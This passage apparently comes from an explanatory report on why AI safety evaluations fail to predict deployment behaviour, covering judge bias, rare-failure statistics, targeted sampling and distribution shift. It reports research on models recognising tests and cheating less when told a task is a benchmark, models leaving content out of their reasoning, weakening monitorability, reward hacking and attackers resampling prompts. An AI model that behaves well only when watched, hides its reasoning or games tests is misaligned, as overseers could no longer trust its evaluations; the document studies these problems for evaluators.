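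The comparison was stricter for OpenAI's simulation of an agent's tools, because both transcripts in a pair had the same beginning and differed only in the final turn. The bound then applies to the distance between the endings, averaged over the beginnings. As the win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, the lower bound on that distance fell from 0.52 to less than 0.01. Williams and colleagues strengthened both the judge's and the simulator's instructions during development, which makes the result more convincing than if they had improved only the simulator.

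| Study | Judge or setting | Win rate before and after the change | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% → 32.8% | 0.70 → 0.19 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 0.55 → 0.28 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 0.47 → 0.32 |
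| Lim and Neo | Invented tests, then continued sessions | 29% → 42% | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated tools | 11.6% → 49.5% | 0.52 → below 0.01 |

A fall in the last column means the judge found less evidence of a difference. The true distance may have fallen by less, or not at all.

### Weak judges

A prompted judge may be a poor detector, since nobody has trained it on labelled examples. Menon, in *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, compared ten test transcripts with ten WildChat conversations and found that both judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

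Balancing the order removes the direct effect of this bias, and the bound requires it, but a judge influenced by order is still less sensitive to content. With the order balanced, the test transcripts won 28% to 45% of comparisons when Sonnet 4.5 judged and 4.4% to 7% when Opus 4.5 did. For the same transcripts, the lower bound on the distance is therefore 0.05 to 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.63 to 0.70 with Opus 4.5.

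When the judges scored each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every real conversation scored higher than every test transcript, a win rate of 0% for the tests. Twenty transcripts are too few to establish that the score distributions don't overlap. Still, someone with only Sonnet's pairwise results would have greatly underestimated how recognisable the tests were.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by using several judges, including the model under test, and by training a classifier on labelled transcripts. They can then rely on the judge with the lowest win rate, because any valid judge gives a lower limit on the distance. The evaluator should choose that judge on one set of transcripts and measure its win rate on another. Otherwise, chance will make the distance look too large. But a later model may detect something that every current judge misses.

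### Real conversations that look like tests

GPT-5.2 wrongly classified 5.38% of production records as evaluations. Williams and colleagues report, from informal inspection, that most of these records involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, it will do so with these users too. False positives would then narrow the gap between benchmark and deployment scores, because the gap depends on the difference between how often the model suspects a test in each setting.

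The false positive rate may be much higher for some kinds of request. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts and found that Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. An evaluator studying harmful requests should therefore estimate the false positive rate from real harmful requests, not from all traffic.

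The bias also affects how to read a win rate. If the test is about harmful requests and the real transcripts are about routine coding, the judge can pick out the test by its subject alone. The low win rate would then show that the two sets differ, but not that the model could tell a harmful test from a harmful real request. Lim and Neo's comparison with the original sessions helps because it shows what win rate real transcripts of the same kind would get.

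### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also had monitors read GPT-5.2's written reasoning for two signs of awareness. One was a statement that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other was "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

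| Source of the records | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
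| OpenAI-Proof QA (research questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues unintended goals, and the reward hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a high score. The last four rows are zero, as expected, because those benchmarks measure ability, not alignment. But GPT-5.2 also never mentioned an alignment evaluation in eight of the 15 sets of scheming tests, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. One set about sabotaging safety research had a rate of 43.68% and accounts for almost all of the 26.80%.

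Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, the two figures are 0% and 99.93%, so the rate of spontaneous awareness could be almost anything.

Newer models mention tests far more often. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its testing of unreleased models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96% of episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

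The 96% figure can't show how far the tests are from real use, because it comes from tests alone. A model that raised the possibility of being tested just as often in real conversations would be unable to tell the two apart.

A model's failure to mention a test in its reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one. According to the same news report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,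 the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Behaving differently in a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts its score only if it changes how the model behaves. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, so the evaluations understated how safe they were in use.

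Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective and telling it a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A benchmark can therefore mislead because a model misunderstands what the benchmark measures, even if the model isn't trying to look good.

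In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised a benchmark without being told and reacted in the same way, the benchmark would show about a fifth of the cheating that occurs in real use. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

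Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour without any sign of this in their written reasoning. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes research on the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos in which the model did so.

More realistic tests have had mixed effects on models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. They suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain about its situation, in which case we would learn little from a partial gain in realism. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic tests, misbehaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. These results don't isolate the effect of awareness, because the revisions also made the scenarios longer and the harmful requests subtler.

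A model that behaves well only in tests may be hiding goals that its developers would correct, or, as Baek and colleagues argue, it may be trying to please the researchers it thinks are watching. They found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. The cause matters for deciding how to train or restrict the model, but either one makes its test score an unreliable predictor of its score in deployment.

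As with formatting, an evaluator can add or remove a suspected cue to see whether the score changes. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest trying statements about what the test measures as well as statements that it is a test. If the score doesn't change, the model probably isn't responding to that cue, but it may be responding to one the evaluator hasn't thought of.

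## What can tests on sampled queries not show?

A test on sampled queries shows how a model behaves on queries like those in the sample. Drawing more queries from the same source makes the result more precise, which helps when a failure is rare in that source. But a larger sample won't show how the model handles things that are missing from the source and will come up in use, such as a determined attacker or a tool that doesn't exist yet.

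### Rare failures

If a model responds harmfully at a rate p, the probability that it gives no harmful response in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if a model gives no harmful response in n tests, its harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 tests produce no harmful response, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

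Kaur uses the same formula to calculate how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The last column of the table gives the chance of a clean result on a test the size of AdvBench.

| True harm rate | Prompts needed | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
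| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

AdvBench is large enough to detect a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, but a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would, more often than not, produce no harmful responses in the test.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. When the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, even one harmful response in 520 would favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should produce about five.

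The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 clean prompts to choose between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 to choose between 0.01% and 0.005%.

An audit of real traffic can be much larger than a benchmark. Williams and colleagues searched a sample of about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's deployment for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They had calculated in advance that finding none would rule out any new type that occurs in at least 0.00286% of turns, or about one in 35,000. A type with that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are at most ten new types, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at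 most 5%.

The calculation assumes that the audit finds every type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is thin, because Williams and colleagues point to one success, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Misbehaviour below the threshold could also be frequent in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If all of that traffic resembled the sample, a misbehaviour just below the threshold could occur about 70,000 times a day.

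More data would reduce this limit, but the evaluator needs ten times as many queries to detect a failure that is ten times rarer.

### Targeted sampling

An evaluator can estimate rare failures from fewer samples by making them more common and then correcting for having done so. Stratified sampling does this with prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do it with responses. They sample from a version of the model that they have steered towards harmful responses, and correct for this with the same importance weighting that evaluators use to reweight a benchmark. If p(y|x) is the probability of response y under the original model and q(y|x) its probability under the steered one, the estimated harm rate on prompt x is

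(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ|x) / q(yᵢ|x)

where k is the number of sampled responses and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as the steered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the steered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the steered model would contain the response, and their weights would add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of never seeing the response.

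Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Targeted sampling gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

These estimates depend heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how the model will respond in deployment, where users choose their own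 words.

Angell and colleagues extend the estimates to many queries by calculating the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above some level τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, this chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in 10,000 has a risk above 10%, a deployment with 30,000 independent queries has a 95% chance of receiving at least one of them. In 2025, Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts, but used the probability of one fixed, hand-picked response as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful response.

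Angell and colleagues made forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests, and these were accurate for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were in both groups. The result is therefore not evidence that such forecasts would work for new kinds of query.

Liu and colleagues do without a second model. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy responses in the groups that seem likely to turn harmful and drop some from the crowded groups, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses, and it is unbiased however they form the groups.

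Precise estimates still require good grouping. In a test on a small story-writing model with a toxicity rate of about 0.001%, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation across runs of 14,336 samples was larger than the toxicity rate, so the estimate from a single run could be far off.

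Targeting also makes an estimate depend on the definition of harm used to generate the samples. In another test, Liu and colleagues generated samples aimed at highly toxic stories, then widened the definition to include milder ones. Two methods that targeted the original definition underestimated the rate by about 60%. Liu and colleagues' own method stayed within 15%, because its samples still come from the original model.

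At even lower rates, estimates can fail completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests methods for estimating how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, a task Wu and Hilton had studied earlier. The models had one to four layers, and the probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs with this effect often found none and estimated zero, which an evaluator could mistake for proof of safety. A method that instead recombined the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the probability.

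Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse depends on the purpose. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated could beat their own, less biased method. When they penalised both errors equally, their method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third.

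All these methods need access to the model's internals, which rules out most outside evaluators of closed models. They also depend on an automated judge to recognise harm. More samples reduce the random error in the estimate but don't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Conditions that are rare in testing

A failure can be rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability that a test prompt meets some condition, δ the probability that a deployment prompt does, and L the difference in the model's failure rate between prompts that meet it and prompts that don't. Srivastava compares this model with a safe one that behaves identically whenever the condition is absent. For at least one of the two,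 any estimate of the failure rate in deployment from m random test prompts has an expected error of at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The second factor is the probability that none of the test prompts meets the condition. When that happens, the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart. Their failure rates in deployment differ by δL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 meets the condition, 20% of deployment prompts do, and the model fails on exactly those prompts. With 500 test prompts, the expected error is at least 0.20 / 4 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.030, or three percentage points. With 3,000 test prompts, the bound falls to 0.25 points. But if no benchmark prompt meets the condition, ε is zero and the bound stays at five points however many prompts the evaluator draws.

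Srivastava also gives a bound for evaluators who choose each prompt in light of the earlier responses:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker, at about 0.02 points for ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 prompts. The proof makes the condition equally rare, on average, in testing and in deployment, so the bound doesn't cover failures that are common in deployment. To cover those, Srivastava needs an additional cryptographic assumption.

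Both bounds assume that the evaluator has no data from the deployment. This is realistic for an outsider with a public benchmark, but not for a company with logs. In the example, a random sample of 20 deployment queries has a 98.8% chance of including at least one that meets the condition, on which the model would fail. Approximate data also help. Srivastava notes that replacing the deployment's distribution with one at a total variation distance of τ from it adds an error of at most τL.

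Replaying deployment queries is less useful if the replay removes a condition that the model's behaviour depends on. For example, the behaviour might depend on the model's actions having real effects, or on the model believing that nobody is testing it. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single policy for everything it takes to be a test, the results are not independent, and even an unlimited number of tests can reveal only so much. The evaluator can still grade the responses that real users received, but only after release.

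The bounds also describe a worst case. Srivastava proves them by constructing hypothetical models, and says the bounds don't imply that typical models behave like these.

A condition can also be common in testing and rare in use, such as the prompt having appeared in the model's training data. Developers train models on much of the internet, which includes many benchmarks, so a model may answer a benchmark question from memory but fail on a similar question from a user. The two sets of prompts could then pass a test for matching topic, length and embedding even though the benchmark score is too high.

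Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, works out when an evaluator can trust such a score. If the model may have trained on the test prompts and the evaluator sees only its answers to them, an accurate evaluation requires that a small number of distinct inputs make up most of the traffic. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask the price of a monthly pass, and a memorised answer is as useful to them as any other. If the 1,000 most common queries make up 80% of the traffic, testing the model on those leaves at most 20 points of uncertainty in its average score.

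For more varied traffic, adding fresh prompts solves the problem, but adding more that the model may have seen does not. Real queries sent after the model finished training are a natural source of fresh prompts.

### Deliberate attackers

A random sample of traffic contains few attacks, and adding ordinary queries doesn't make up for that. Suppose attackers send 0.1% of all queries. Leaving those queries out changes the prompt distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation distance, so the model's average score changes by at most 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, even though those queries could include every request for serious help with a crime.

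A company can look for attacks in its own logs, but outside researchers have no large public collection of attacks. Even good logs show only the attacks people tried on earlier models. Attackers change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones, so past attacks are not a random sample of future ones.

Attackers can also resend a prompt until they get the response they want. If a prompt has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful response, a user who sends it once will almost never see one, but an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The attacker can raise that chance by looking for a more effective wording.

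The best reply is to measure how well skilled people can break the model instead of treating attacks as draws from a distribution. Kaur's analysis covers this kind of red-teaming and counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. The attempts aren't independent, because the attacker adapts each one to the results of the last. A second trial requires a different team to start from the beginning.

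Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.90) = 9. An evaluator using a fixed benchmark to decide between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing a harmful response, to get equally strong evidence. But if the red team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a red team's failure informative.

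Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To estimate the first, a developer has to let the team attack a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them. The second rate is harder to estimate, because nobody can be sure that a model is acceptable. Even with both rates, the result applies only to attackers whose skill, time and tools are similar to the team's.

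### Feedback from the model's responses

In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first response. If x₁ and x₂ are the user's first two messages and y₁ is the response between them, the probability of the exchange is

p(x₁) × p(y₁|x₁) × p(x₂|x₁, y₁)

A new model replies differently to first messages, and this changes which second messages it receives, even if users and their first messages stay the same. Suppose the old model asks a clarifying question after 10% of first messages and the new model after 40%, and that every user sends a second message, which answers the clarifying question if there was one. The share of second messages that answer a clarifying question then rises from 10% to 40%, so the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new second messages is at least 0.30.

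Replay misses this effect because it puts the new model into conversations that the old model helped write. A larger sample of old conversations would have the same flaw. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a single-turn approximation, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

That result suggests that feedback within conversations matters little for the misbehaviour measured, though simulated users often behave unlike real ones, which could have hidden a benefit. More direct evidence comes from comparing replays of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations with replays on its own. The results differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, which includes both the effect of feedback and any drift in what users asked. Feedback may have a larger effect when two models differ more in style or ability.

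Feedback also works over longer periods. People who find a model good at contracts may bring it more of them, and people who get poor answers may stop using it. A replay before release can't include these changes, because they haven't happened yet.

A company can measure how a new model changes what people ask by giving it to a random group of users during a gradual release and comparing their later queries with everyone else's. Random assignment makes the new model the only systematic difference between the groups. A two-sample test can then show whether the queries changed, provided it keeps each user's queries together when it shuffles users between groups. Following the groups for two weeks will reveal changes within conversations, but not habits that take months to form.

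### New tools and uses

When a developer adds a new tool, no past query was written with that tool in mind. Before a chatbot could book flights, for example, users either didn't ask it to or asked differently than they would afterwards. Reweighting past queries can't supply the missing ones, and Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling would be insufficient if old conversations offer too few opportunities for a new ability to cause harm.

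Replaying sampled conversations revealed calculator hacking because the model had misused a browser during ordinary use. The same method might miss the first serious failures with a payment tool, since these could come from requests that appear in no log.

Limiting a new use limits its effect on the average score. If the developer restricts a tool to 2% of queries and the other 98% stay the same, the average can't move by more than two points. But for some tools the average isn't the main concern, since a few wrong payments could matter more than thousands of poor answers. Before release, the evaluator can test invented scenarios or borrow queries from a service that already has a similar tool. Both can reveal failures worth fixing, but neither gives a failure rate for the new deployment. Once a small group of real users has the tool, the evaluator can start sampling their queries, and from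 then on more data helps.

### Open-ended use

A more basic objection is that open-ended use may have no distribution for a benchmark to match. Mukundan and colleagues accept that one can always assign a probability to every possible input, but argue that this gives no reason to expect future users to follow those probabilities. What people type depends on their choices, the model's responses, and the design of the interface and the work around it. A record of past conversations doesn't reveal the process that will produce future ones. Without a justified assumption connecting past conversations to future ones, they argue, a benchmark average can't guarantee performance in the intended use.

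If two explanations of a hidden cause predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is true. This applies to forecasts too. A log of this month's queries can't show whether next month's queries will be similar or will change completely on the first of the month. Both hypotheses fit the log equally well, whether it holds a thousand queries or a billion.

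The best reply is to make a smaller claim, limited to the queries that a service received in one period, such as March. Those queries are a fixed, finite collection, so an evaluator can sample from them at random. If the model passes 77.4% of 1,000 random March queries, the 95% interval for its pass rate on all the March queries runs from about 74.8% to 80.0%. This interval is valid whatever made people send those queries, because the randomness comes from the evaluator's sampling and not from the users.

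A claim about April also depends on April's queries being similar to March's. The March data can't prove this, but the evaluator can test it by publishing a forecast for April and checking it in May. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to trust the next one, though a weaker reason when the service is about to change.

Mukundan and colleagues allow such claims in some cases, accepting that an evaluator may be able to defend a distribution for a bounded workflow. The transit chatbot is a plausible example, since its users want a fairly small number of things. Elsewhere, they recommend testing a range of scenarios and plausible environments, and stating which tasks, groups of people, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions the evidence covers.

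They add that when the evidence supports only a range of values, the decision should be justified across the whole range. In the five-category example, the deployment average is 71.2% when 15% of queries are about coding and 23% ask for advice. Suppose the evaluator can't predict next year's mix, but expects advice to make up between 13% and 33% of queries, with coding making up the difference. The average could then be anywhere from 67.2% to 75.2%. A company that needs a pass rate of at least 65% can go ahead without knowing the exact mix. If it needs 70%, it can't, and a larger sample of this year's queries would not settle whether next year's average will be high enough.
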